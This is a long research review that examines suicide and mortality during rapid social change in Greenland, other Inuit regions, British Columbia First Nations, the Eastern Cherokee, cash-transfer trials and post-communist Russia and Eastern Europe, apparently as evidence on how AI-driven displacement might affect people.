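*The Transition from the Historical Inuit Suicide Pattern* (Hicks, Bjerregaard and Berman) gives a much lower early rate, 0.3 per 100,000, and attributes it to Alfred Bertelsen, a Danish doctor who compiled Greenland's early health statistics. This is almost certainly a slip, because Bertelsen's data contain ten suicides in thirty years. That is about 0.3 a year, which in a population of about 14,000 makes a rate of 2.4 per 100,000.

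The corrected figure may still be too low. According to *The Epidemiology of Suicide in Young Men in Greenland*, a systematic review, Bertelsen suspected that some suicides were recorded among the many accidental deaths. Much of his information came from church books. The Lutheran church did not accept suicide, and a finding of suicide affected the funeral, so although the clergy had a reason to establish the facts, families had a reason to conceal them. There are no published figures for 1934 to 1950. Officials recorded one suicide in the 1950s and 23 in the next five years, and better reporting may account for part of the increase.

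But hidden deaths could not account for most of the increase. At the rate of the late 1980s, Greenland in Bertelsen's day would have had about 17 suicides a year, but Bertelsen found one every three years. The rate also quadrupled between the early 1970s and the late 1980s, while a single national register covered all deaths. Homicides, which are harder to overlook, increased over the same period. Björkstén, Kripke and Bjerregaard (2009), in *Accentuation of suicides but not homicides with rising latitudes of Greenland*, counted one homicide in each of 1969 and 1970, and 19 in 1988.

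The suicide rate has fallen only a little since its peak. Landslægeembedet, the office of Greenland's chief medical officer, registered 50 suicides in 2025, or 88 per 100,000 residents. That was the highest rate since at least 2018, and the average for 2018 to 2025 was 78. These figures include Danish residents, so they slightly understate the rate among Greenlanders. Denmark's rate is between 10 and 12.

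### Born after 1950

The increase was concentrated among the young, especially young men. Between 2000 and 2011 the suicide rate was 416 per 100,000 among men aged 20 to 24, compared with 74 among men aged 55 and over. Bjerregaard and Larsen compared people born in the 1950s, 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and found that the rate in every group peaked at ages 20 to 24. The peak was lowest for those born in the 1950s and highest for those born in the 1960s. The later the decade of birth, the younger the people who died. After age 30, the four groups had similar rates. "It's the children of the modernization period," Jack Hicks, a former adviser on suicide prevention to the government of Nunavut in northern Canada, told CTV News about the pattern in Greenland.

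In the 1950s, when the programme began to displace hunting, officials recorded almost no suicides among adults of any age. The rate soared when people who had never been hunters reached their twenties. This pattern fits poorly with the simplest version of the contact argument, that people despair because newcomers or machines outclass them. If that were the cause, skilled adults should be the first to suffer, as the HackerNoon essay claims. The worst of the measured harm fell on the next generation, but older Greenlanders did not escape entirely. Even the rate for men over 55 is now far above anything in the early records, and older people may also have suffered in ways the records don't show.

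The increase also came at different times in different places. In Nuuk, the capital, the rate peaked in the early 1980s and then fell, and since the late 1980s it has been lower than in the other towns of West Greenland. Rates in the western villages started low and rose steadily until they matched those of the towns. East and North Greenland have had the highest rates since 1985. The overall rate from 1970 to 2011 was 87 in Nuuk, 61 in the western villages and 188 in the east and north.

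Bjerregaard and Larsen suggest that Nuuk had its suicide crisis first because it modernised first, and recovered because it became the richest and best-served part of the country. The east and north modernised later and stayed poor. The two researchers acknowledge that their data do not test this explanation directly. Migration could also have contributed to the gap, if young people with better prospects moved to Nuuk and more troubled ones stayed behind. The gap was still wide in 2025, when the suicide rate was 64 per 100,000 in Nuuk and 193 in Tasiilaq, in the east, though a few deaths can change the rate a lot in a small district.

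### Alaska and Nunavut

Hicks compared suicide rates in Greenland with those in other Inuit regions. Among Alaska Natives, the rate began climbing steeply in the mid-1960s. In Greenland, the sharpest increase came in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In Nunavut, the rate more than tripled in the twenty years after 1983, to about 120 per 100,000. In all three places, it rose most among young men.

Hicks and colleagues asked whether this order matched the order in which governments had intervened in Inuit life. They had no direct measure of intervention, so they used the fall in tuberculosis, because treatment was one of the first services governments brought. Tuberculosis declined first in Alaska, then in Greenland and last in Canada's Eastern Arctic. In each region, suicide rose some years later, among the first generation to grow up in towns. They also noticed that regions that changed later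 ended up with higher suicide rates, and suggested that a more compressed transition does more damage.

The match in timing makes it much harder to blame something peculiar to Danish rule. But three regions can be ordered in six ways, so two orderings would match by chance one time in six. The idea about compression rests on equally few cases, and the Alaskan figures include Native peoples who are not Inuit. Falling tuberculosis also marks the arrival of government in general, which in Canada included residential schools where staff abused children, and it does not measure how fast daily life changed.

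Suicide was not new to the Inuit, either. The anthropologist Franz Boas wrote in 1888 that it was not rare among them, and police files that Hicks found record 27 Inuit suicides in Canada's Northwest Territories between 1920 and 1945, according to the Jackson School of International Studies. In 1971 the psychiatrist Robert Krauss described a change in who died by suicide in Alaska. In the older pattern, the sick, the old or the bereaved took their lives after reflection and sometimes after talking to their families. In the new pattern, young people died suddenly, often after drinking, and their communities condemned the act.

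In both Alaska and Greenland, the places that have modernised most now tend to have the lowest suicide rates. Around 2000, the rate among Alaska Natives was 53 per 100,000 in rural areas and 14.5 in urban ones. This pattern fits better with harm from the transition, followed by some recovery where jobs, schools and health care are good, than with lasting harm from modern life itself, which should affect cities most. Hicks and colleagues found that measures of cultural continuity vary too little between Inuit communities to explain much of the difference in their rates, although they seem to explain differences between First Nations communities in British Columbia.

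### Drinking, childhood and lost roles

The best evidence on causes is about alcohol and childhood. Under colonial rule, traders could not sell alcohol to ordinary Greenlanders. General sale became legal in 1955, and by 1960 Greenlanders were drinking more per person than Danes. Consumption kept rising until 1987, except during a few years of restrictions around 1980, and then dropped sharply.

Bjerregaard and Larsen examined how this affected children, using a 2014 health survey. Interviewers visited 11 towns and 8 villages, and 63 percent of those invited took part. Of the 2,064 Inuit participants, 1,841 also filled in a confidential questionnaire about their childhood and whether they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Among people born in 1950, 12 percent said there had often been alcohol problems in their childhood home, compared with 29 percent of those born between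 1975 and 1979.

People who had bad childhoods were more likely to have suicidal thoughts. Among men who reported sexual abuse in childhood, 24 percent had recently considered suicide, compared with 9 percent of other men. For women the figures were 18 and 6 percent. After adjusting for year of birth and other factors, the odds of suicidal thoughts were about three times as high for abused men and four times as high for abused women. Men who grew up with frequent alcohol problems in the home had nearly four times the odds of suicidal thoughts. The odds of having been sexually abused were also higher in such homes, almost five times as high for men and about three and a half times for women. Bjerregaard and Larsen think that drunken parents often could not control what happened in their homes.

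Together these results suggest that rapid change and newly legal alcohol led some parents to drink, that their children suffered neglect or abuse, and that some of those children became suicidal as young adults. This would explain why the harm came about twenty years later and was concentrated among the young. It might also explain why women in East Greenland reported more suicidal thoughts, since the regional difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for childhood abuse.

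The survey cannot prove the first step, because it did not measure how much each family's life had changed. It collected all its data at one time, and people in distress may remember their childhoods as worse than they were. Surveys also miss many of the people at greatest risk. When Bjerregaard and Larsen followed up people invited to a survey in 1993–1994, about two-thirds of the later suicides in the group they studied were among those who had not taken part.

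The dates also fit only roughly. People born in the late 1970s were the most likely to report drinking at home, but those born in the 1960s had the highest suicide rate in their early twenties. This older group reached that age around the time the whole country was drinking most, so their own drinking may have mattered as much as their parents'. Alcohol is not a complete explanation, because consumption fell steeply after 1987 and by the mid-2010s had been at the Danish level for about two decades, while the suicide rate remained many times higher than Denmark's.

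The loss of roles probably contributed to the rise in suicide, though mostly through its effect on families. In CTV News' *Research tracks Inuit modernization with suicide*, Hicks suggests that the upheaval left some parents unsure of their own place and unable to give their children convincing role models. This is plausible and would fit the delay, but researchers have not measured it as they have measured drinking and abuse. Men die by suicide more often than women in most countries, so the high rate among men is weak evidence that the loss of hunting was a cause. A 1996 report for Canada's national Inuit organisation blamed the collapse of the sealskin market in the 1980s, but in Greenland, at least, the suicide rate was already climbing fast in the 1970s.

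Language and status divided people in the new towns. Administration and much of education were in Danish, which put people who spoke only Greenlandic at a disadvantage. A young Greenlander could therefore grow up in a town that Danes had planned and largely ran, and be unable to get the better jobs. In a 1963 study, both Greenlanders and Danes complained of unequal treatment. The later health surveys did not ask about discrimination, so nobody knows how much it contributed to suicide.

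Suicide may also have become partly self-sustaining. Losing someone to suicide raises a person's own risk, and most Greenlanders have lost a friend or relative this way, according to *Beyond geopolitics* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal. Bjerregaard and Larsen suggest that people may also have increasingly come to see suicide as an acceptable answer to their problems. Either process could keep the rate high long after the original causes had weakened, though neither explains why it first rose.

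### How benign was the programme?

In their 2016 article, Bjerregaard and Larsen call the colonisation of Greenland relatively benign, and conclude that even subtle pressures can damage mental health. If they are right, Greenland is close to the kind of case the contact argument depends on. They point out that Greenlanders escaped slave labour and mass settlement, and that doctors treated their tuberculosis in Greenland, while Canada sent Inuit patients south. Epidemics had killed many people in earlier centuries, but infectious disease was declining when suicide began to rise. The modernisation programme also had humane aims and popular support, but its record is considerably worse than "benign" suggests.

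In 1951 Danish authorities sent 22 children to Denmark to make them more Danish, so that they could return as role models. When they came back, most went to a children's home in Nuuk instead of to their families. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in 2020 and again in person in 2022, when six of the 22 were still alive. She told the survivors, "You were part of something that should never have happened" (*Mette Frederiksens tale ved undskyldningsarrangement for de grønlandske børn*, translated from Danish).

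The commission had promised not to force anyone to move, but the authorities still forced some communities out. In 1953 they gave Inuit families in the Thule district a few days to leave their homes near an American air base. In 1972 they closed Qullissat, a coal-mining town that once had more than 1,000 residents. Hot Air's *The Arctic suicides* (2016) describes the disruption of another settlement, Kangeq, and links such upheavals to drinking, neglect and violence in families. Residents of villages that received no investment had little choice but to leave, even when nobody ordered them to.

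For about 25 years from 1964, the state paid public employees born in Greenland less than colleagues from Denmark for the same work, under a rule known as the birthplace criterion. A large income gap remained in 2013, when people born in Greenland earned on average 55 percent as much as residents born elsewhere, although that figure does not compare people in the same jobs.

The programme's success led to the contraception campaign. Because fewer children were dying, the population grew quickly, and in 1957 the chief medical officer began to press the Danish ministry about it. Officials dismissed the concern at first but later saw population growth as a threat to living standards. Doctors began fitting contraceptive coils on a large scale in the second half of the 1960s. By 1970 at least 4,000 women and girls, about half of those of childbearing age, had one, according to BBC's *Greenland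 contraception scandal victims hear Danish PM's emotional apology* (2025).

Some women had asked for a coil, but nobody can now establish how many had not, because doctors did not have to record consent and seldom did so in the files that survive. Jensen and colleagues collected accounts from 354 women, most of whom said they had not agreed to the contraception they received. Some had been 12 at the time. Many said they had been raised to obey adults and did not know they could refuse a doctor. Others described infections, heavy bleeding and infertility.

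In September 2025 Frederiksen went to Nuuk to apologise, and said that Denmark had wronged the women because they were Greenlanders. The expert panel split and issued two reports in August 2026. Jacobsen and Barsoe (2026) report that both found human rights violations, and neither concluded that the campaign met the legal definition of genocide. The two reports differed on whether the abuse was systematic. The day before they were released, Denmark passed a law to pay each affected woman 300,000 kroner, about $47,000.

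The coils cannot have directly caused many of the suicides, because most of those who died were young men. But the campaign shows how little say Greenlanders had in how officials changed their lives. Greenland is therefore weak evidence that change harms people who control it.

### What speed alone can explain

Greenland's rapid modernization coincided with legal alcohol, foreign management, lower pay for local people and the emptying of villages. Alaska and Canada went through a similar combination of changes. No comparable Inuit region made the same changes slowly and under its own control, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the harm a slower programme would have avoided.

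A few facts suggest that the speed of modernization mattered. The western villages initially changed less and had lower rates. Parents who had grown up in hunting camps had to raise children in apartment blocks, with no older generation to show them how, and a slower move would have given them more time to learn. But speed does not easily explain why rates are still above 70, decades after the fastest change. Poverty, damaged families and repeated bereavement are more likely reasons.

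Greenland also shows that a community that regains control of its affairs may have to wait a generation to benefit. The island gained home rule in 1979, and its suicide rate was higher in the following decade than ever before. The people who died by suicide in the 1980s had grown up before home rule, so the high rate does not show that home rule failed.

Slowing the whole programme would also have meant more deaths. In 1958 Greenland had about 25,000 people, and births exceeded deaths by 34 per 1,000, so at least 850 babies were born each year. At the 1950 infant death rate, nearly 130 of them would have died. Halving that rate saved about 64 babies a year. By comparison, an average of about 54 people a year died by suicide in the late 1980s, the worst five-year period, and 69 in 1987, the worst single year. Hospitals and tuberculosis treatment could hardly have come too fast, but Denmark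 could have brought them without also lifting restrictions on alcohol sales or running down the villages.

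## Self-government and shared income: British Columbia and the Eastern Cherokee

We cannot tell from the Inuit records whether people with more control over the changes would have fared better. The First Nations of British Columbia allow a closer comparison. Canadian governments had outlawed their religious practices, suppressed their languages and taken over their children's schooling, but by the late 1980s some communities had regained much more control over their affairs than others. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina gained a different advantage in 1996, when it began paying its members a share of the profits from its own gambling business.

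### Six markers and 97 deaths

*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) used coroners' records of every suicide in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. The two psychologists matched the deaths of Native people to 196 bands, the local communities that Canadian law recognises. Among Native people aged 15 to 24, the suicide rate was 108.4 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province.

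They suspected that cultural continuity protected young people. A community has cultural continuity to the extent that it keeps its own institutions, language and connection to its past through a period of change. No agency measured this, so they chose six markers that officials recorded for every band. The table gives annual suicides per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24.

| Marker | Bands with it | Bands without it |
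|---|---|---|
| A large measure of legal self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| An early claim to traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils attend a school the band runs | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| A building set aside for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

The youth suicide rate was 137.5 in bands with none of the six markers, while bands with all six had no youth suicides. The rates may be somewhat too high, because the calculation divides by five although the dates span six years, but this does not affect the comparison between bands.

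In a later chapter, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, the same researchers repeated the study for 1993 to 2000 and included adults. All six markers were again associated with lower suicide rates, as were two new ones, a band council with a majority of women and local control of child and family services. Bands with all eight markers had no suicides.

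In *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (2007), Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde then looked at language. In bands where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their own language, the youth suicide rate was 13 per 100,000, compared with 97 in other bands. Language knowledge still predicted lower suicide rates after they took the six original markers into account, though few bands had that large a share of speakers.

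### The theory of self-continuity

Chandler and Lalonde had begun with a theory about individuals. They argued that many people have suicidal thoughts at some time but hold back because they care about the person they will become. This requires believing that the future person will still be them. Children justify this belief with simple facts, such as keeping the same name or fingerprints. Older adolescents point to a lasting character, or to a story in which their past explains their present. A teenager who has outgrown one way of thinking but not yet found another may feel no connection to their future, which makes passing misery more dangerous.

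A culture can help a young person through this period by giving them a shared past and expectations about adult life. If the culture is in disarray too, the young person loses both. The theory therefore predicts that harm will be greatest among adolescents and young adults, as in Greenland, rather than among skilled adults outclassed by a rival.

To test the part of the theory about individuals, the researchers gave adolescents comic-book versions of *Les Misérables* and *A Christmas Carol* and asked why Jean Valjean and Scrooge were still the same people at the end. They also asked the adolescents why they were still the same people they had been before. All of the more than 200 ordinary young people could give some answer, and so could psychiatric patients who were not suicidal. Of about 50 actively suicidal adolescents tested by 1998, 84 percent could give no answer.

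The difference is striking, but the researchers interviewed the patients when they were already suicidal, so despair may have destroyed their sense of a future rather than resulted from its loss. The suicide study in British Columbia included no such interviews, so it could not show that young people in bands with more markers had a firmer sense of themselves.

### Chance, control and reverse causation

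Most bands are so small that one death produces a very high rate. Chance alone would also leave many bands with no youth suicides. If the 97 youth suicides had fallen at random on 196 bands of equal size, about 119 bands would have had none. The actual number was 111, which Chandler and Lalonde emphasized and took as evidence that communities differed greatly. The later chapter states that more than 90 percent of the suicides in this first period occurred in fewer than 10 percent of the bands. This cannot be right if 111 bands had none and the other 85 had at least one each.

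The comparison by marker is more reliable because it pools many bands. The self-governing bands had 2,201 young people and, at the published rate, two suicides. They would have had about 13 at the rate in the remaining bands. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although suicides often cluster, and one cluster in one self-governing community would have narrowed it considerably. In their replication, Chandler and Lalonde also report that the same communities generally had low or high rates in both periods, which would not happen if the differences were only luck.

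The original six markers may measure local autonomy as much as culture, an objection raised in *Cultural Continuity, Traditional Indigenous Language, and Diabetes in Alberta First Nations*. Likewise, *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999–2020* classes five of the six as advocacy and empowerment, and only the cultural building as culture. That building had one of the weakest links with suicide, and self-government had the strongest. The six markers are therefore better evidence for collective control (a community's power to decide whether, how and how fast to adopt a change) than for tradition, for which the language study is better evidence.

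In the Alberta study, bands where more people knew their language also had less diabetes. This suggests that knowing the language is a sign of a community in good general health, which weakens the case for a theory specifically about suicide and the self.

The most serious objection is that cause may run the other way. A band needs capable leaders, money and some unity to pursue a land claim for years or run a school, and a band in which families are falling apart and young people are dying has less of all three. Chandler and Lalonde checked one version of this problem, the possibility that governments handed over child services according to how many children were already in care. On average, 1.1 percent of children were in care in communities without suicides and 1.4 percent in communities with them, a small difference in the direction the objection predicts. A better test would follow bands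 from before they gained control until well afterwards, which neither study did. Chandler and Lalonde conceded in 1998 that some third factor might explain the link, and *The RISC Research Project*, a study of injuries in the same province, describes the link as "not causal".

Poverty is an obvious candidate for the third factor. Chandler and Lalonde built a poverty index from unemployment, crowding, education and similar measures, and found almost no relationship between a band's poverty and its suicide rate (a correlation of 0.11). Kumar and Tjepkema (2019), in *Suicide among First Nations People, Métis and Inuit*, followed individuals across Canada from 2011 to 2016 and found that income, employment, education, marital status and place of residence accounted for 78 percent of the extra suicide risk among First Nations people. Both results could be correct, because nearly all the bands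 in British Columbia were poor. Poverty could therefore explain why their average rate was high without explaining which bands had the highest rates.

Finally, a pattern found by comparing communities may not hold for the people in them, as with literacy in Robinson's census example. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* used data on individuals and found that children whose parents saw them as valuing their cultural identity did no better than other children. A parent's impression is a crude measure, and a community's institutions might protect even young people who care little for tradition. Still, the result does not support programmes that try to prevent suicide by making individuals feel more attached to their culture.

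Communities in British Columbia with similar histories and similar poverty fared differently depending on their institutions, which is the kind of evidence needed to assess the contact argument. It is moderate evidence that control protects people, and rather weaker evidence that it does so by giving them a sense of continuity over time.

### The Cherokee payments

The Eastern Cherokee live in the mountains of western North Carolina. In 1993, before the payments began, researchers started the Great Smoky Mountains Study, a survey of mental health among 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13 in 11 counties. About 350 of the children were American Indian. Researchers interviewed the children and their parents every year until the children were 16, then interviewed the children at intervals into adulthood.

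From 1996, the tribe paid every member an equal share of part of the profits twice a year, whether or not they worked, were married or lived on the reservation. It held children's shares in trust. The annual payment rose from $500 to about $9,000 during the study, according to *Association of Family Income Supplements in Adolescence With Development of Psychiatric and Substance Use Disorders* (Costello, Erkanli and colleagues, 2010).

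Children in poor families have more psychiatric problems than other children, but it is hard to tell why. Poverty may harm them, or their parents' troubles may cause both the poverty and the problems. The payments created a natural experiment because they raised some families' incomes regardless of how the parents behaved. The researchers also had several years of interviews from before the payments began, and neighbouring families who received nothing.

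*Relationships between Poverty and Psychopathology* (Costello, Compton and colleagues, 2003) reported the first results. The payments lifted 14 percent of families out of poverty, while 53 percent stayed poor. Before the casino opened, children in the families that later escaped poverty had an average of 4.28 psychiatric symptoms, compared with 2.75 among children who had never been poor. In the four years after it opened, the children who escaped poverty improved until they matched those who had never been poor, while children who remained poor did not improve.

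The improvement was limited to disruptive behaviour, such as defiance, fighting and stealing. Anxiety and depression did not change. Writers on AI worry most about a harm that is closer to depression than to bad behaviour, so this first result is not very reassuring.

*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) compares schooling and crime among the younger children, who spent more years at home while the payments came in, and the oldest. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year was associated with one more year of education by age 21 and a 22 percent lower chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17. Children in families that received payments attended almost two and a half more days of school per quarter.

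Akee and colleagues note that young Cherokee who finished high school could start collecting their trust money at 18, while those who dropped out had to wait until 21. This rule may explain some of the gain in schooling. It applied to the oldest children too, but they were already about 16 when the payments started and had less time to respond.

### Following the children to age 30

The adult results also differed by age group. The youngest group had lived at home with the payments for about six years before turning 18, and the oldest for about two. Costello and colleagues found that by age 21, 31 percent of the youngest Cherokee group had a psychiatric disorder, compared with about 41 percent of each older group. The benefit was mainly fewer alcohol and cannabis problems. Income that participants received as adults had no effect on their mental health.

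*Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) followed the participants to age 30. After adjusting for differences in childhood, it found that those whose families had received payments had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety as other participants, and half as many of depression. They also had better physical health and finances and took fewer risks. Larger and longer-lasting payments were associated with larger benefits.

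These later results need more caution than the earlier ones. The raw scores for health, finances and risky behaviour were worse among the Cherokee than among their neighbours, and became better only after the researchers adjusted for the Cherokee participants' greater disadvantage in childhood. The apparent effect of larger payments is also weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis counted non-Indian participants as receiving zero, so any lasting difference between the two groups would show up as an effect of money. Families with two Cherokee parents received more, but their children also had two parents at home, which may also have helped them. The comparison at age 21 between Cherokee age cohorts avoids the problem of comparing two peoples.

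The benefits also changed at every stage, from better behaviour in childhood to fewer alcohol and cannabis problems at 21 and less anxiety and depression by 30. Copeland and colleagues think this is because different problems are typical of each age. That is reasonable, but some outcomes will usually improve in a study that measures many, and the benefit for alcohol at 21 did not appear at 25 or 30.

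There is also some evidence about the next generation. *Intergenerational Effects of a Casino-Funded Family Transfer Program on Educational Outcomes* compared the third-grade reading and mathematics scores of children whose mothers had grown up with the payments for different lengths of time. Ten more years of payments in a mother's childhood were associated with scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in both subjects.

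### What changed at home

In *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) tried to find out how the money helped children. They estimated that it raised household income by about $3,500 a year, or about 15 percent, in the period they studied. Behavioural symptoms fell by 23 percent of a standard deviation, and the children with the most symptoms improved most.

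Parents reported that they supervised their children better and argued with them less. Fewer said they had a poor relationship with the other parent. Children separately reported enjoying time with their mothers more, so the improvement was not only in parents' perceptions. Parents did not work fewer hours, and they were no more likely to marry or separate. Akee and colleagues infer that less financial strain made parents easier to live with. Researchers suspect that roughly the reverse happened in Greenland, with upheaval harming parents first and their children afterwards.

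Akee and colleagues also found that emotional symptoms fell by 37 percent of a standard deviation. The 2003 study had found no change in anxiety or depression, but it compared groups by poverty, while Akee and colleagues compared them by age and ancestry. However, Akee and colleagues also found that the children's neuroticism scores rose by 26 percent of a standard deviation. These scores were based on parents' answers about matters such as low mood and feeling unloved, while the drop in emotional symptoms came mostly from the children's own answers. Parents and children therefore seem to have given different accounts, and the evidence on emotional health in adolescence is mixed.

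The payments also did some harm. In *Positive Income Shocks and Accidental Deaths among Cherokee Indians*, Bruckner, Brown and Margerison-Zilko (2011) found that from 1990 to 2006, accidental deaths were about 2.6 times the expected number in months when the tribe made large payments. Interviews and surveys of behaviour suggested that people may have been travelling more and consuming more things that were bad for them. Smaller, more frequent payments might have prevented some of these deaths. Akee and colleagues (2013) found that the extra income raised body weight more among children from the poorest households than among other children.

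### Trials of unconditional cash

If money alone produced the Cherokee gains, giving money to other poor families should produce similar gains. Randomised trials can test this more cleanly because they assign the payments at random.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial. He funded it partly because he was interested in how people would live if AI took over much of their work. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or moderate incomes. The larger payment added about 40 percent to the average household's income.

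*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients felt less stress and distress and had more secure access to food in the first year. By the second year the gain in mental health had disappeared, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small improvement. Physical health did not improve at any point. A 2025 paper from the same trial, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found no meaningful effect on most outcomes in the children's school records.

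Mental health also improved temporarily in Stockton, California, where 125 residents received $500 a month from 2019. They were less anxious and depressed than the comparison group after one year, but the difference disappeared in the second, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic also complicates the OpenResearch trial, because the government sent cheques to both groups in the trial's early months.

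Baby's First Years, a trial in four American areas, gave 1,000 low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month, starting at their child's birth. According to results published in 2025, the larger payment had not improved the children's language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity by age four. *The Effect of the Earned Income Tax Credit on Physical and Mental Health* (Muennig, Belsky and colleagues, 2023) found no economic or health benefit in Atlanta from a tax credit of up to $2,000 a year, but participants had to file a tax return to receive it, and many did not.

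A German trial had a better outcome. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen and the research institute DIW Berlin gave about 120 people €1,200 a month for three years, and reported in 2025 that recipients had better mental health and were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They kept working about as much as before. The American result from OpenResearch deserves more weight for adults in general, because that trial had far more recipients and the German recipients all lived alone.

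The trials and the Cherokee study found similar results for adults but different results for children. The money that Cherokee participants received as adults had no measurable benefit for their mental health by age 21, and the OpenResearch payments had no lasting benefit for adults either. OpenResearch paid each household roughly three times as much as the Cherokee families gained in the years that Akee and colleagues studied, so the size of the payments cannot explain why the Cherokee children did better.

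The Cherokee income was permanent, however, which may matter. A parent who knows the money will stop in three years has reason to keep worrying. Akee and colleagues make a similar point about lottery wins, which Swedish researchers found did little for winners' children. The children in Baby's First Years may also be too young to show the benefits, since the Cherokee gains came in adolescence. The Cherokee results could also overstate the effect of the money, because recipients were not chosen at random and the sample of Cherokee children was small.

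### A business of their own

The Cherokee also owned the source of their income. The tribal government managed the revenue and, according to Copeland and colleagues, invested about half of the proceeds in the community. *Impacts of Casinos on Key Pathways to Health* explains that Congress legalised tribal casinos to help tribes fund their own governments, build infrastructure and create jobs. A Cherokee family's payment was therefore a member's share in a common enterprise, while an OpenResearch participant received money from strangers and might not know anyone else who did.

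Akee and colleagues report that new tribal programmes did not begin until the early 2000s, by which time even the youngest children in the study had turned 16. Better clinics and schools therefore cannot explain the gains in adolescence, though they may have contributed to the results at 30. Pride in the business or closer ties within the community could have helped earlier, but the study did not measure them.

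One of the 2003 findings is evidence that ownership isn't necessary. Costello and colleagues saw similar improvements in non-Indian children whose families left poverty in the same years but had no share in the casino. Their parents may have escaped poverty because they were already coping better, so this comparison is weaker than the one with the payments, but it suggests that higher income helps children whoever provides it.

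Prosperity in the surrounding area is not enough, though. Charette and Goodman-Bacon (2023), in *"Deaths of Despair" and Economic Opportunity*, found no relationship between local economic conditions and Native American deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol combined. *Native American Deaths of Despair and Economic Conditions* (2019) shows that a similar null result hid two opposite patterns. In places with stronger economies, fewer Native Americans died by suicide but more died from drugs, and the economic conditions of white residents drove much of the overall relationship.

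The Cherokee case supports giving families with children a steady, permanent income. It doesn't show whether a dividend from an AI company or a national government would work as well as one from the tribe's own casino. Nobody has run a trial that pays some communities from an enterprise they govern and others the same amount from an outside source.

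## Economic transition at different speeds: Russia, Eastern Europe and China

The Cherokee families received new money while most of the economy around them stayed the same, whereas in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union nearly everything changed at once. Communist governments lost power between 1989 and 1991, and about 400 million people began to move from central planning, in which the state set prices, owned the large firms and found almost everyone a job, to a market economy. Some governments made the change in two or three years and others put it off, so researchers can examine whether faster change did more harm. China also left central planning, but more gradually, and its people grew much richer during the transition.

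### Who died in Russia

*Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005) reports that life expectancy at birth in Russia fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994 for men, and by 3.3 years for women. Bad records cannot explain the fall, because Soviet officials had long registered nearly every death.

Economic crises usually kill the very young and the very old, but the crisis in Russia hit middle-aged adults harder. Between 1989 and 1994, death rates rose by 74 percent among men aged 35 to 44 and by 59 percent among women of that age, but by only 14 percent among men aged 75 to 84. Infant mortality fell over the decade. Men with little education fared worst. *Causes of declining life expectancy in Russia* (1998) attributes a third of men's lost life expectancy to heart disease and stroke, and another third to injuries, including suicides, homicides and road accidents.

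The worst harm in Russia fell on adults in the middle of their working lives, whereas in Greenland it fell on people who grew up after the change. The contact argument predicts the Russian pattern, since it expects harm to people whose skills and standing lose their value. But Russian men of that age also drank heavily, which could also explain the pattern.

Brainerd and Cutler examined several possible causes of the increase in deaths. Patients had to pay more for hospital care, but deaths in childbirth, which good care can almost always prevent, hardly changed. Smoking and obesity changed too little to matter, and few people were underweight. The evidence did support two causes, drinking and the stress of expecting a bad future. They seemed about equally important, but together they left much of the increase unexplained.

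Men in other former Soviet republics also died younger. Brainerd and Cutler give these figures.

| Country | Fall in male life expectancy (years) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6.6 | 1989–1994 |
| Kazakhstan | 5.0 | 1989–1996 |
| Estonia | 4.6 | 1989–1994 |
| Latvia | 4.5 | 1989–1994 |
| Lithuania | 4.2 | 1989–1994 |
| Ukraine | 3.7 | 1989–1994 |
| Belarus | 3.3 | 1989–1994 |
| Uzbekistan | 1.6 | 1990–1994 |

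Fast reform in general cannot explain why so many people died. Poland and the Czech Republic both reformed quickly, yet life expectancy in both countries rose almost continuously from the start of the reforms. Poland freed most of its prices on a single day, 1 January 1990, and the Czech government transferred much of its industry to citizens by selling them cheap vouchers to exchange for shares. Belarus had hardly begun to privatise by 1994, yet its men lost more than three years of life expectancy.

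Job losses match the pattern of mortality in Central Europe better. *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 1989 and 1995 employment fell by 1 percent in the Czech Republic, 12 percent in Poland and 22 percent in Hungary. Of the three, only Hungary had a noticeable mortality crisis, in which male life expectancy fell by 1.5 years between 1988 and 1994.

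### The dispute over mass privatisation

The best-known argument about the speed of transition is that privatising state firms very quickly increased deaths. Stuckler, King and McKee made this argument in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (The Lancet, 2009). They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years, through vouchers or give-aways to the firms' managers and workers.

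They then compared yearly death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, adjusting for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and initial differences between the countries. Mass privatisation was associated with a short-term rise of 12.8 percent in the death rate (margin of error 7.9 to 17.7 percent). When they replaced their own definition of privatisation with an index from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), the estimate was 7.8 percent. They suspected that unemployment was the link, because male unemployment rose by 56 percent with mass privatisation.

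Even if this estimate is right, privatisation explains only part of the crisis. Stuckler told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the death rate among working-age men rose by 42 percent in Russia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia. The estimated effect of 12.8 percent is less than a third of that.

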